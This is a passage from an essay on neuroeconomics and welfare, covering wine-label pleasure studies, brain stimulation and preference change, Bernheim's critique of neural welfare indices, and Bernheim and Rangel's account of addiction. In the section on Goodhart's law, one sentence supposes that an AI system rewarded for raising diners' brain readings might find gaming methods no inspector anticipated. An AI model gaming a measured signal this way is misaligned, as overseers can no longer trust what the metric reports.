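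For a hedonist it does, and it makes no difference that the pleasure came from a label. But a hedonist also has to count what the label costs her. Suppose she pays 40 francs for the 10-franc wine. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the higher price label added about half a point of pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 6. The extra 30 francs might have bought her lunch the next day, which she might have enjoyed much more. A scan taken while she drinks can't measure the pleasure she missed at lunch. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, having to pay for the wine had no effect on how pleasant people found it, so the cost may not affect the reading at all.

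If the host is paying, the hedonist's answer is simpler. Almenberg and Dreber advise hosts to reveal the price, since guests gain a lot if the wine is expensive and lose little if it is cheap. But Schmidt and colleagues found that showing a low price reduced people's pleasure, which suggests it would be better to hide the price of a cheap wine.

A preference theorist has to ask what the drinker wanted. She got what she wanted if that was a pleasant evening, but not if it was a wine worth 40 francs, even if she never finds out. Most people would refuse to pay 40 francs if they knew the shop next door sold the same bottle for 10, so a theory that counts only informed preferences will usually imply that the purchase was bad for her. The false label might still be acceptable under that theory if the wine were free. Someone could reasonably want to be told that a wine is expensive so that she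 enjoys it more, although asking for this might spoil the effect.

On an objective list theory that counts both pleasure and knowledge as goods, the false label adds pleasure but takes away knowledge. The theory needs to weigh the two goods against each other, and a brain reading can't provide the weights. An honest label on an expensive bottle is easier to judge, since it adds pleasure without deceiving anyone. A simulated life full of pleasant experiences raises the same conflict between pleasure and knowledge on a much larger scale.

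A case from medicine resembles the wine case. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with deep brain stimulation although it hadn't reduced her symptoms. A hedonist would say that the treatment worked, while a doctor who had promised to treat the disorder would have to say that it hadn't, even though neither would be misreading her brain.

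### When the reading becomes the target

Sellers already have reasons to steer the signal. According to *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, an expensive wine sometimes sells better than a comparable cheap one because people take the price as a sign of quality. In the Stanford News account, Plassmann and colleagues describe the pleasantness of an experience as a signal that the brain learns from. A customer who enjoyed a wine because of its label may therefore want that wine next time.

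Suppose a restaurant chain scans a sample of diners and pays its managers a bonus for high readings. Before the bonus, the readings might be a fair guide to how good each restaurant is, because the better ones serve better food. With the bonus, a manager will look for the cheapest way to raise them. If the readings follow the ratings in Basel, she could do well by buying the 10-franc wine and labelling it 40 francs. It would score 3.04, compared with 2.60 for an honestly labelled 65-franc wine, and it costs 55 francs less a bottle. Soon a restaurant's readings would mostly reflect how its manager labels the wine.

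This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. The scanner may work as well as it did before, but the reason one restaurant's reading is higher than another's has changed.

Managers could also use context normalization to raise the signal. In the earlier example of items worth 20 and 70, removing the better one raises the average reading from 45 to 66.7, so a shop that earned a bonus on that average would have an incentive to stop selling it.

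A clinic could face the same temptation. If the Tübingen hospital had been paid for the happiness its patients reported during the test, 5 volts might have looked like the best setting, although the patient found it too much. Synofzik had also asked about his anxiety, and he and the patient used both answers to choose 3 volts. Using several measures makes gaming harder, but a clinic could still neglect anything that isn't measured.

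The chain could use blind tastings to catch managers who use false labels, but these would also leave out any real enjoyment people get from an honest label. They wouldn't catch a manager who switched to better lighting or heavier glasses, unless the inspectors thought to remove those too. An inspector has to decide which influences are part of a good meal and which are cheating, because the readings don't distinguish between them. An AI system rewarded for raising the readings might find methods that no inspector had thought of.

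Werner and colleagues call the label effect a "two-edged sword" because it can increase both drinkers' enjoyment and sellers' profits. They recommend teaching the public about it, which would help people avoid overpaying but might also reduce their pleasure.

### Which preferences should judge the change?

So far the drinker has kept the same basic wants, but in Mr. B.'s case the stimulation changed the preferences that a preference theorist would use to judge it. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve distinguishes a person's limited preferences, which are about her situation with her tastes and values held fixed, from her extended preferences, which also cover which tastes and values to have.

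If Mr. B. cares only about enjoying music, a change in his taste from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash is easy to judge. His limited preferences have changed, but he still has an extended preference for whichever music gives him more pleasure. Voorhoeve gives the similar example of a hedonist whose taste changes from fish to steak. Such changes are hard to judge when the person's extended preferences change as well.

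In Voorhoeve's main example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would acquire a banker's values along the way. Each number in the table shows how far a life satisfies his extended preferences, from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best:

| | Judged with an artist's values | Judged with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's values | 0.8 | – |
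| Successful banker with a banker's values | 0.3 | 1 |

The 0.8 means Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. By his present values, the best life is being a successful artist, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's values.

One method measures each life by the values Paul would have while living it. His welfare then rises from 0.8 to 1 if he becomes a banker, although he now dreads the change. The other method measures both lives by his present values, so his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3, although as a banker he would think he had the best life possible. Voorhoeve objects that the first method neglects Paul's interest in shaping his own values, and that the second measures the banker's life by values he would no longer hold. Averaging the two doesn't help much. If Paul had been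 an artist for 30 years and a banker for ten, an average weighted by time could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, even if as a banker he saw no value in them.

The first method is also easy to exploit. An institution rewarded for satisfying people's preferences could change those preferences to match what people already have, which is often cheaper than giving them what they want. A neural value signal has the same weakness, since steering someone's wants towards what is already on offer would raise the readings without improving the offer.

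Voorhoeve sets aside changes in preference that come from coercion, oppression or damage to a person's ability to think, because these causes may discredit the new preferences. Brain stimulation is hard to classify because it acts on the brain without giving the patient reasons, as a manipulator might, but it can also free him from a disorder that had dominated his life.

It would help to know whether patients endorse such changes before, during and after treatment, but the cases seldom cover all three. Mr. B. agreed beforehand to treatment for his disorder, but he could hardly have agreed to a new liking for Johnny Cash. During treatment he called himself a new and improved version. Mantione and colleagues report what music he played when the battery ran down, but not what he then thought of the person he was under stimulation. The man in Tübingen wanted more stimulation while he was already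 receiving it, which is weak evidence that he would have asked for it while receiving none.

One patient with Parkinson's disease was clear-headed but bedridden when his stimulator was off. When it was on, he could move and look after himself, but he was manic. His doctors could find no setting that avoided both problems. They judged him competent to decide while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors could therefore follow a choice he made while clear-headed, without relying on what he said while manic.

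Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors should deliberately use the fact that stimulation is reversible. They point out that a treatment can affect both whether a patient is able to make medical decisions and which option the patient picks, so switching the stimulation on or off could help doctors find out which treatment the patient more authentically prefers.

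Asking a patient the same question with the stimulator on and with it off is a good way to find out whether a preference depends on the current. If he gives the same answer in both states, doctors have more reason to trust it. If he is able to decide in only one state, they can ask him in that state, which will sometimes be with the stimulator on. Before his operation, Mr. B. was often overwhelmed by panic and compulsions, so his judgment without treatment was not neutral. But if a patient can think clearly in both states and gives different answers, the comparison doesn't show which answer doctors should follow.

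A brain scan couldn't settle whether to believe the patient with the stimulator on or off, because it would reflect whichever values the patient had at the time, including any that the stimulation had helped to produce. Choosing between a scan taken with the stimulator on and one taken with it off would require the same decision about which version of the patient to believe.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main projects. The list would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want to have, so steering someone's wants against her will would count as a loss even if she was pleased with the result. The usual objection is that a single list, with the same weights for everyone, doesn't fully respect each person's own view of her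 good. Voorhoeve replies that measures based on preferences can't fully respect it either once people's preferences change. The patient with Parkinson's disease would still have faced a hard choice, because mobility and a clear mind would both be on the list and he had to give up one of them.

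## Could a brain reading ever overrule a person's choice?

Patients with brain stimulators sometimes want different things when the current is on than when it is off, so their doctors have to decide which answer to follow. Someone whose answer never changes is a harder test for brain readings. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, Bernheim (2008) imagines a person who always chooses A over B, however the choice is presented, while a neural index of welfare clearly ranks B higher. Bernheim would side with the choice and assume the index had missed something that mattered to the person.

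Suppose Clare spends every Saturday with her father, who has dementia and lives in a care home, instead of going to the beach. Her brain readings are higher at the beach, but she still visits him when she is tired, when the sun is out and when her brother offers to go instead. It is more plausible that the scanner has failed to measure how much she values the visits than that she has chosen wrongly every week.

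Clare's choice could also be right without being best for her. Daniel Hausman argued in 2009 that people's preferences are not always self-interested, so satisfying them doesn't always make people better off. If Clare goes only for her father's sake, the index may be right that the beach would be better for her, but this wouldn't justify keeping her from visiting him. Bernheim's case is about whether to declare someone better off with B, so we'll assume that Clare visits because she thinks it makes her own life better.

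### Five obstacles to a neural index

To build a neural index of welfare, researchers must first find the brain regions where activity reflects welfare. Bernheim points out that brain regions aren't labeled. Scientists call a kind of activity pleasurable because people report pleasure when it occurs, or because they keep choosing whatever produces it.

The builder also has to include every relevant brain region. Showing that one signal matters is easier than showing that no other signal does, so an index may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to measure. Bernheim suspects that this would favour physical sensations over abstract emotions. For example, the warmth of the sun on Clare's skin might show up more clearly than her relief at having kept a promise.

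A brain region that registers welfare may also respond to other things, which would distort the reading. Averaging many scans would remove most of this error if the other activity varied at random, but that activity may depend on the person's surroundings. For example, a care home is a more complicated place than a beach. If complexity lowers the reading, the care home will still read too low compared with the beach, even averaged over a hundred visits.

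Even with clean signals from every relevant region, someone has to combine them. Suppose one region registers comfort and another registers closeness to other people:

| | Comfort | Closeness | Total, equal weights | Total, closeness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting her father | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Going to the beach | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The beach scores higher if the signals get equal weight, and the visit scores higher if closeness counts double. The brain may combine the signals itself, and a scientist might be able to read the total, but Bernheim asks what evidence would distinguish that total from one of its components. If there is no total, or nobody can find it, people have to choose the weights without guidance from brain data.

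The last obstacle is adding readings over time. Suppose we have an overall reading for each day, and the visit gives Clare 4 on Saturday and 7 on Sunday, while the beach gives her 6 and 4. If we add the two days, the visit wins by 11 to 10. But Clare may think about Sunday on Saturday. If her Saturday reading already sums up both days, we should use it alone, and the beach wins by 6 to 4. If thinking about Sunday merely gives her a pleasant feeling on Saturday, that feeling is part of Saturday's welfare and we should still add the days. We can't tell from the readings which is true.

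Adding up moments also requires assumptions that Daniel Kahneman set out in 2000 and Fumagalli (2011) questions in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*. One is that the order of the moments doesn't affect the total. But a day at the beach is probably more enjoyable after a week of work than after a week at the beach. Kahneman and his colleagues reply that order isn't a problem if each moment's reading already includes the effects of what came before. Fumagalli doubts that existing measures include all of these effects, and asks how anyone would check.

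Better scanners could miss fewer brain regions and pick up fewer stray signals. But they would not show how much weight to give comfort and closeness, because that depends on how much each matters to Clare's welfare.

### Can an index correct the evidence behind it?

Bernheim considers finding the regions the most fundamental obstacle but in some ways the least troublesome, since scientists can use people's choices or reports as a guide. Relying on that guide becomes a problem when they want to use the index to correct those same choices or reports.

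If scientists pick a brain region because its activity tracks choices, and then trust that activity over what people say about their happiness, they are in effect trusting choices over reports, and choices are presumably the better guide to welfare. If they instead pick a region because its activity tracks reports, it is hard to see how the activity could show that the reports are wrong. In both cases, the index provides no independent evidence about whether to trust choices or reports.

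Some happiness researchers argue that brain activity, bodily measurements and reported feelings support one another as measures of well-being because they correlate. Bernheim calls this argument circular. The correlations show that the measures have something in common, but that could be excitement rather than well-being. He also wonders why anyone would use a scan to predict, imprecisely, how happy someone will say she is when they could ask her.

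### Two rankings from the same data

Bernheim puts the objection more exactly as a problem of identification, which is whether the available data, with stated assumptions, can fix the value of something nobody observes. Let E stand for Clare's environment, including any parts of her past that affect her welfare. The environment produces neural signals, s. Her well-being, u, may depend on both:

u = V(s, E)

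E appears separately because something like having a free choice might affect how well off she is in a way that the signals don't reflect. The happiness she reports, h, may depend on all three:

h = R(u, s, E)

Researchers can observe her reports and some of her neural signals in many environments. They can't observe u or the rules V and R. Suppose they find this:

| | Neural signal (s) | Reported happiness (h) |
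|---|---|---|
| Visiting her father | 4 | 5 |
| Going to the beach | 6 | 7 |

Her well-being might equal the signal, with her reports one point too high. In that case, she is better off at the beach, by 6 to 4.

Visiting her father might also add 4 to her well-being that the signal doesn't capture. Her well-being would then be 8 on a visit and 6 at the beach. She still reports one point more than her well-being at the beach, but she reports three points less at the care home, perhaps because it feels wrong to call herself happy there. Her reports are again 5 on a visit and 7 at the beach, so the same data fit the opposite ranking.

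Both versions are sensible, in that a stronger signal means more well-being and more well-being means a higher report. Scanning Clare every week for a year would not help, because both versions predict the same results every week. Bernheim shows that the problem is general. We can assign any level of well-being to each environment and still fit the signals and reports, if we assume that the environment directly changes well-being by whatever amount the signals don't explain, and directly changes the reports by whatever amount well-being doesn't explain.

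Extra assumptions can solve the problem. If reports always rise with well-being and nothing else affects them, Clare is better off wherever she reports more happiness. But then the scans add nothing to the reports. Bernheim also finds this assumption untenable, because people adjust the scale to their situation. Someone rating her happiness from 1 to 7 must decide what the numbers mean, and she may use 4 for a typical day. If Clare's typical day improves over two years, she could answer 4 at the start and at the end.

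Researchers can correct for some differences in how people use scales. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If Clare answers these a point lower than her brother, her 4 for happiness may mean the same as his 5. But this assumes that she uses the happiness scale the same way she uses the calibration scales, and her calibration answers can't show what she now counts as a typical day.

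A further difficulty is that people get used to hardship. *Which Problem of Adaptation?* (Van der Deijl, 2017) separates a worry about measurement from a worry about what welfare is. Someone who adapts to poverty may report more happiness only because her scale has shifted, or she may really be happy and still be badly off. Brain readings could help with the measurement worry, but only if the signal doesn't also adapt to her circumstances, and context normalization suggests that it does.

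### Would an accurate measure be enough?

Fumagalli (2013) thinks that even if scientists overcame all these problems, their readings still wouldn't settle questions about welfare. In *The Futile Search for True Utility*, he separates three notions that writers often confuse: decision utility, experienced utility, and neural utility, which is a value signal that some researchers hope to measure directly in the activity of particular brain areas. He doubts that economists should base their theory of choice on any neural or psychological notion of utility. Like Bernheim, he worries that scientists have to use choices and reports to find the signal. He adds that the recordings fit several accounts of which areas compute the signal and in how many stages.

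In *(F)utility Exposed* (2019), Fumagalli concludes that such measures could not directly inform welfare analysis or policy even if they were accurate. He explains the reasoning most clearly in his earlier thesis. Before anyone can use a reading to judge a life, someone has to decide that what it measures is what makes a life go well. Drugs can produce very pleasant sensations and still ruin a person's life, so many people would reject pleasure as the standard.

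Even people who accept that standard have to decide which pleasures and pains to count. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's memory of an unpleasant episode depends mostly on the average of its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. Suppose two medical procedures hurt as follows:

| | Total pain | Average of worst moment and end |
|---|---|---|
| Pain of 8 for ten minutes | 80 | 8 |
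| The same, then pain of 4 for five more minutes | 100 | 6 |

A patient who has had two painful procedures may choose to repeat the longer one because she remembers it as less bad. A perfect pain meter would show that it involved more pain, but someone would still have to decide whether her doctor should go by the total pain or by her memory.

Fumagalli is right that relying on a brain reading requires a moral judgement, but so does relying on a choice, as Noah Smith pointed out in reply to Gul and Pesendorfer. Fumagalli's argument therefore shows that a scanner can't replace that judgement, but it gives no reason to favour choices over scans. If a government had already decided to reduce pain, an accurate pain meter would be very informative.

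Fumagalli (2025) has since defended one answer to the moral question in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, which replies to the main objections to theories that count only informed preferences. On such a theory, Clare's readings could at most be evidence of what she would want if she were informed, and her steady choice is usually better evidence.

### Simulated lives

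Bernheim also objects to a perfect neural index, developing a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could feel as if she were writing a great novel while floating in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are.

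In Bernheim's version, a malevolent authority secretly connects everyone to a machine that reproduces all the neural activity of a long and satisfying life, then exploits them while they are connected. These lives would score very highly on a neural index. Bernheim expects that almost everyone would find this abhorrent. He concludes that welfare must include more than brain activity, such as real freedom and a grasp of reality.

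This version is a weaker argument about welfare than Nozick's because it has a villain. We can condemn the authority for deceiving and exploiting people even if their lives are going well for them. Nozick's machine deceives only people who have agreed to it, so people's reluctance to use it is better evidence that they care about more than experience.

A hedonist can accept that the simulated life is just as good for the person as a real life that feels the same. She can also explain why people are reluctant to choose it. They may fear that the machine will break, have responsibilities they don't want to abandon, as Clare does, or simply prefer the life they know. To test the last explanation, we can imagine Clare discovers that her life so far has been a simulation and that she can leave it for a real life she knows nothing about. If she hesitates, she may value familiarity rather than reality.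 The philosopher Roger Crisp, who argued in 2006 that the view should be taken more seriously, named Nozick's machine as one of the two main objections behind hedonism's decline.

The hedonist's reply is coherent, but it answers only the objection to a perfect index. If all feelings depend on the brain, a hedonist can drop the environment from the equation for well-being and write u = V(s). That seems to rule out the version in which visiting her father adds 4 to Clare's well-being directly. However, s must include every relevant signal, and a scanner records only some of them. The extra 4 could come from a feeling of closeness that the scanner misses, and the data would still fit both rankings.

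Hedonists have a plausible case for overruling some choices. They would say that the patient who picks the longer procedure is making a mistake, unless her better memory of it spares her at least as much distress later as the extra pain causes. Bernheim would agree that it was a mistake if she changed her mind after seeing a minute-by-minute record of the pain, because he respects informed choices. He and the hedonist would disagree only if she saw the record and still chose the longer procedure. A doctor who overruled her then would be imposing a theory of welfare that she may not share.

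### What thermometers suggest

The circularity argument seems to apply to thermometers too. At first, people could check them only against their own sense of hot and cold, but they came to trust thermometers more than that sense. A deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, although a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. An imperfect standard can therefore help people build an instrument that later corrects it.

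Brain readings could sometimes correct reports in the same way. Suppose Clare has rated her happiness during 500 scans, and a rating of 7 usually comes with a reading of about 70. One day she says 7 while the care home's manager is standing beside her, and the reading is 30. Researchers could reasonably suspect that she is being polite. A reading might also pick up an anxious mood that she has stopped noticing. The philosopher Daniel Haybron thinks people can make this kind of error about their own feelings. Bernheim's circularity argument is too strong if it rules out every correction, because researchers can calibrate a reading on reports in general and still use it to question a particular report.

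Physicists also faced a version of the identification problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would already have needed an accurate thermometer. In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault instead checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when filled with air at different densities. Regnault could therefore prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

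Neuroscientists could test for the same sort of consistency. A good index should rank Clare's Saturdays in the same order whatever else she has done that week. Context normalization suggests that raw value signals would fail this test.

Comparing different types of evidence can help as well. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2016 that using several independent sources helps to control for the likely errors of each. With three measures, we can work out how much to trust each one. Suppose that choices, reports and brain readings each rise in a straight line with welfare, apart from errors that are unrelated to welfare and to one another. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their separate correlations with welfare, so

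(readings' correlation with welfare)² = (readings with choices) × (readings with reports) / (choices with reports)

where each bracket on the right is a correlation that researchers can observe. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the answer is 0.2, and the readings have a correlation of about 0.45 with welfare. The same method gives about 0.67 for reports and 0.89 for choices.

This meets Bernheim's demand for explicit assumptions, but the assumptions would be hard to defend. The errors are probably related, since the options someone has just seen can affect both her brain readings and her choices. The three measures might also all reflect something other than welfare, and the formula would then measure how well each one tracks that instead. Alexandrova and Haybron made a related criticism of research on well-being questionnaires in 2016. They accept checking a questionnaire against other evidence,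 but say that researchers avoid the theory of well-being they would need to do it properly.

None of this would justify overruling Clare. A reading can reveal a mistake if it fits her usual pattern better than one odd report or choice does. But she chooses to visit her father every time, so the index contradicts her usual pattern. To prefer the index, we would need to trust it more than all of her choices together, even though scientists had to rely on people's choices and reports to build it.

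### When choosing changes the outcome

A steady choice can still be a poor guide to what someone else should give a person, as Bernheim's later work shows. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, use an example from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she would feel terrible about being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she would love someone else to take over the decision and give her everything. With $10 to divide, her welfare might look like this:

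| | Money | Guilt | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma splits the money | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Norma keeps it all | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Someone else gives her all of it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Norma can't show that she prefers the last outcome by choosing it. If she could hand the decision to someone who was certain to give her everything, she would still feel responsible and refuse. A government that relied on her choices would give her $5 and think it was doing what she wanted.

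Bernheim and colleagues' solution is to ask people what feelings they expect from each option, then use their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. If Norma will give up at most $2 to avoid two points of guilt, avoiding each point is worth $1 to her. Researchers can then estimate her welfare in situations she would never choose. In an online experiment, this method implied that people were better off with a given split of money when a computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal splits. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction alone were not enough to measure welfare, because other feelings also helped predict what people chose.

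This is a good reason to give someone an outcome she would never pick, and a scan that recognised guilt could in principle replace the questions about feelings. But the scan would not measure Norma's welfare independently of her choices, because the weight on guilt would still come from them. The same might apply to Clare if she visits her father mainly to avoid feeling guilty. She could be better off at the beach on a Saturday when the home closes to visitors, even though she would never choose to skip a visit.

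### People who cannot choose or speak

Clare's father can no longer say whether he enjoys her visits, and the staff make most decisions for him. Newborn babies and some people with severe brain injuries are in a similar position. We can't learn what they want or how they feel simply by asking them.

Scanners have helped some patients to communicate. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that a man who seemed unable to communicate could answer yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining either playing tennis or walking around his home. The scanner conveyed his own answers, so nobody had to decide which brain activity reflected his welfare. A welfare reading would be more useful for people who can't follow such instructions.

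Researchers would have to learn how readings relate to feelings in people who can speak, then assume that the relation is the same in Clare's father. Dementia damages the brain, so this assumption is weakest for the people who most need the readings. Scans from early in his illness, when he could still describe his feelings, would help only if the disease hadn't changed the relation since then. So his carers should compare the readings with other evidence, such as his expression, his appetite and whether he pulls away when a nurse moves his arm.

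Even a rough reading could be useful when a mistake would do little harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a patient is in pain, and a scan detects pain in 80% of people who have it but gives a false alarm in 20% of those who don't. A positive result raises that chance to 63%, and a negative result lowers it to about 10%. A doctor might reasonably give him a mild painkiller after a positive result, but the same evidence would be far too weak for deciding whether to keep him alive.

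A reading could also conflict with a choice he made before he became ill. Suppose he wrote ten years ago that he would not want treatment for pneumonia if he could no longer recognise his children. He now has pneumonia and doesn't recognise Clare, but his smiles and brain readings suggest he had been enjoying his days. A hedonist would give more weight to the enjoyment, and a preference theorist who counts past wishes would give more weight to the document. The readings could make his doctors more confident that he enjoys his life, but they can't show whether that enjoyment should outweigh what he wrote.

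## Can brain data show which choices are mistakes?

Bernheim would trust Clare's choice over a neural index because she makes the same choice every time. Many people are less consistent. Someone may refuse a drink in the morning and accept one that evening, and anyone who wants to respect her choices has to decide which one to follow. Bernheim thinks brain data could help show which choices were properly informed, while choice would remain the standard of welfare.

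### A ranking built from choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options that works even when people contradict themselves. They write it as xP\*y:

x is better than y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available

"Never" covers different times, places and ways of presenting the options. Bernheim and Rangel call these ancillary conditions, meaning features of a decision that may affect what someone picks but aren't part of what she gets. If someone else chose a car for her, its colour would stay the same, so colour is part of what she gets, but the moment at which she decides would no longer apply, so it is an ancillary condition.

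Suppose Dana is a recovering alcoholic with three ways to spend this evening. She can drink wine with her friends, have soft drinks with them, or stay at home. Her choice depends on whether she makes it in the morning or at the bar:

| Options | Choice in the morning | Choice at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks or wine | Soft drinks | Wine |
| Soft drinks or home | Soft drinks | Soft drinks |
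| Wine or home | Home | Wine |
| All three | Soft drinks | Wine |

She never chooses home when she could have soft drinks with her friends, so soft drinks are better for her than home. The rule doesn't rank wine against soft drinks, because she has chosen each over the other. It doesn't rank wine against home either.

If we discard the choices at the bar, the rule ranks all three options, with soft drinks first, then home, then wine. If we discard the morning choices instead, it ranks wine first, then soft drinks, then home. Discarding choices can only add rankings between options, but which rankings it adds depends entirely on which choices we discard.

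The rule can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never ranks options in a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Dana could not choose any of them when all three were on offer. The argument assumes we know, or can predict, what she would pick from every set of options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice.

### Grounds for discarding a choice

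Suppose a planner sees that a man sometimes picks A and sometimes B, then discovers that he picked B only when he had no chance to learn an important fact. Under ordinary welfare economics, the planner should go by the choice of A. Bernheim argues that the planner should do the same if the man had the fact in front of him but ignored it, forgot it or misread it, because in each case the fact didn't inform his choice.

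Brain data could be evidence of such a failure. In Bernheim's example, someone chooses A when he hears the options described, and B when part of the description is in writing. We would go by his choice of A if the room was dark, if an eye doctor found that he was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process what he sees.

Bernheim and Rangel call a person's choice a mistake if she made it under suspect conditions and it contradicts her choices under better ones. American tourists who step in front of London traffic are making mistakes in this sense. A scan is only one way to find suspect conditions, and a simple test of what someone knew would often be enough. Scans would be most useful when people can't tell that they have misread something.

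### The account of addiction

Addiction is Bernheim and Rangel's main application. Their argument has four steps:

1. The brain learns which cues, such as the sight of a bar, predict rewards. It corrects its forecasts using reward prediction errors.
2. Addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system that carries those errors, so each dose registers as a pleasant surprise even when the user fully expected it.
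3. The forecasts therefore keep rising, and cues linked to the drug come to predict more reward than it delivers.
4. Choices made near those cues rest on bad information, so welfare judgements should go by choices made elsewhere.

The neuroscientist David Redish worked out the mathematics of the second and third steps in 2004. In simplified form, the model of Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, is

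error = reward − forecast + d, or d if that is larger

where d is the part of the dopamine signal that the drug produces directly. Take the earlier example of office coffee worth 10, where the forecast moves by half the error each time, and compare it with a drug that is also worth 10 but has d = 1:

| Times used | Forecast for coffee | Forecast for drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
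| 5 | 9.69 | 10.81 |
| 25 | 10 | 20.81 |

From the fifth use on, the error for the drug stays at 1, and each use adds another 0.5 to the forecast. This endless growth depends on the minimum in the formula. If the drug just added 1 to an ordinary error, the forecast would level off at 11. Redish thinks real forecasts are highly unlikely to grow forever, since the body adapts to drugs. In simulations where dopamine lost 1% of its effect with each dose, the forecasts stayed finite and the model behaved much the same.

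On this account, the choices Dana makes at the bar don't count, so soft drinks are best for her. Bernheim notes that the bar might also change how much she enjoys a drink, but says she "presumably" allows for this when she commits herself in the morning. That needs testing too, because in the morning she may underestimate how unpleasant it will be to sit through the evening with a craving. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to assume that our future tastes will be like our present ones.

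Bernheim and Rangel's earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), suggested instead that cues put people into a "hot" mode, in which their attention narrows to the drug and they take it whatever their preferences. In the later version, they take it because their forecasts are inflated. Both explanations lead to the same judgement about welfare, so the judgement doesn't depend on getting one mechanism right. But this also suggests that much of the support for the judgement came from behaviour rather than the brain. Bernheim and Rangel already knew that many addicts ask for treatments that will stop them using, and that some call their drug use a mistake even while they are doing it.

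### How the account has held up

There is good evidence that cues matter. American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after coming home than other young male addicts, plausibly because they left the cues behind. According to *Prelude to Passion* (2008), reward circuits in cocaine users respond even to drug cues they don't consciously see. Such a response could influence a choice before the person can think about it.

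The evidence that drugs keep producing a false surprise is more mixed. Redish's model predicts that in experienced users dopamine rises twice, at the cue and again at the drug. Recordings from rats trained to take cocaine show both rises, but *Disordered gambling* describes tests in humans as less clear-cut. The model also predicts that "blocking" does not occur with cocaine. Normally, once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine is always a surprise, rats should learn about the tone as well. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine.

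Gambling is a further problem because people can become addicted to it without taking anything that acts directly on dopamine. *Disordered gambling* therefore questions whether drugs are uniquely able to cause addiction. If they aren't, either gamblers' forecasts become inflated in some other way, or the second step isn't needed to explain addiction.

Rats also don't generally overvalue cocaine, which they would if the forecast of its value kept rising. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) reports that rats rank it low when they can choose something else. Rats had seemed to value cocaine highly because they would press a lever many times for a dose, but cocaine is a stimulant and makes them more active. When the experimenters added a ten-minute wait after each dose, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweetened water.

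A more basic challenge is that the craving may not be a forecast at all. Berridge and Aldridge trace cue-triggered cravings to decision utility rather than to predicted utility, which is how good someone expects an outcome to be. On this view, Dana could predict exactly how little she will enjoy the wine and still crave it strongly. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) describes experiments in which addicts' drug seeking didn't match the value they said the drug had for them. The paper attributes the mismatch to a bias in their habits, while their considered valuation of the drug stays low.

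If either account is right, Dana isn't misinformed. Bernheim and Rangel mention that brain data might also reveal impairments that stop people from doing what they want. Such an impairment could be a separate reason to discard her choice at the bar, but identifying one requires knowing what she wants.

Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, write that human studies haven't convincingly supported the theory that habits take over from deliberate control. Bickel (2017) reviewed seven theories of decision-making in addiction and compared the field to a science that has yet to agree on its basic ideas. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that Bernheim and Rangel's model doesn't explicitly cover the many people who recover on their own, and extends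 the model to include them.

### The rational-addiction reply

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts plan ahead like other consumers. In their theory, using a drug now makes using it later more rewarding, and someone may knowingly accept this because the pleasure comes sooner than the harm. In a later version, cues can change people's tastes. On this view, wine is really worth more to Dana at the bar than it was in the morning, and each of her choices is right when she makes it.

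Dana's wish to commit herself in the morning doesn't refute this approach. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, options that people don't take can still make them worse off. Dana might want the wine out of reach because resisting it is unpleasant, even if every choice she makes is the best one available to her.

Addicts respond to incentives. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that smokers cut down when they expect prices to rise later, which takes foresight. Holton and Berridge (2014) note that addicted pilots and anaesthetists who face drug tests do well at quitting. These facts are consistent with Bernheim and Rangel's model, in which people plan sensibly when they are away from cues.

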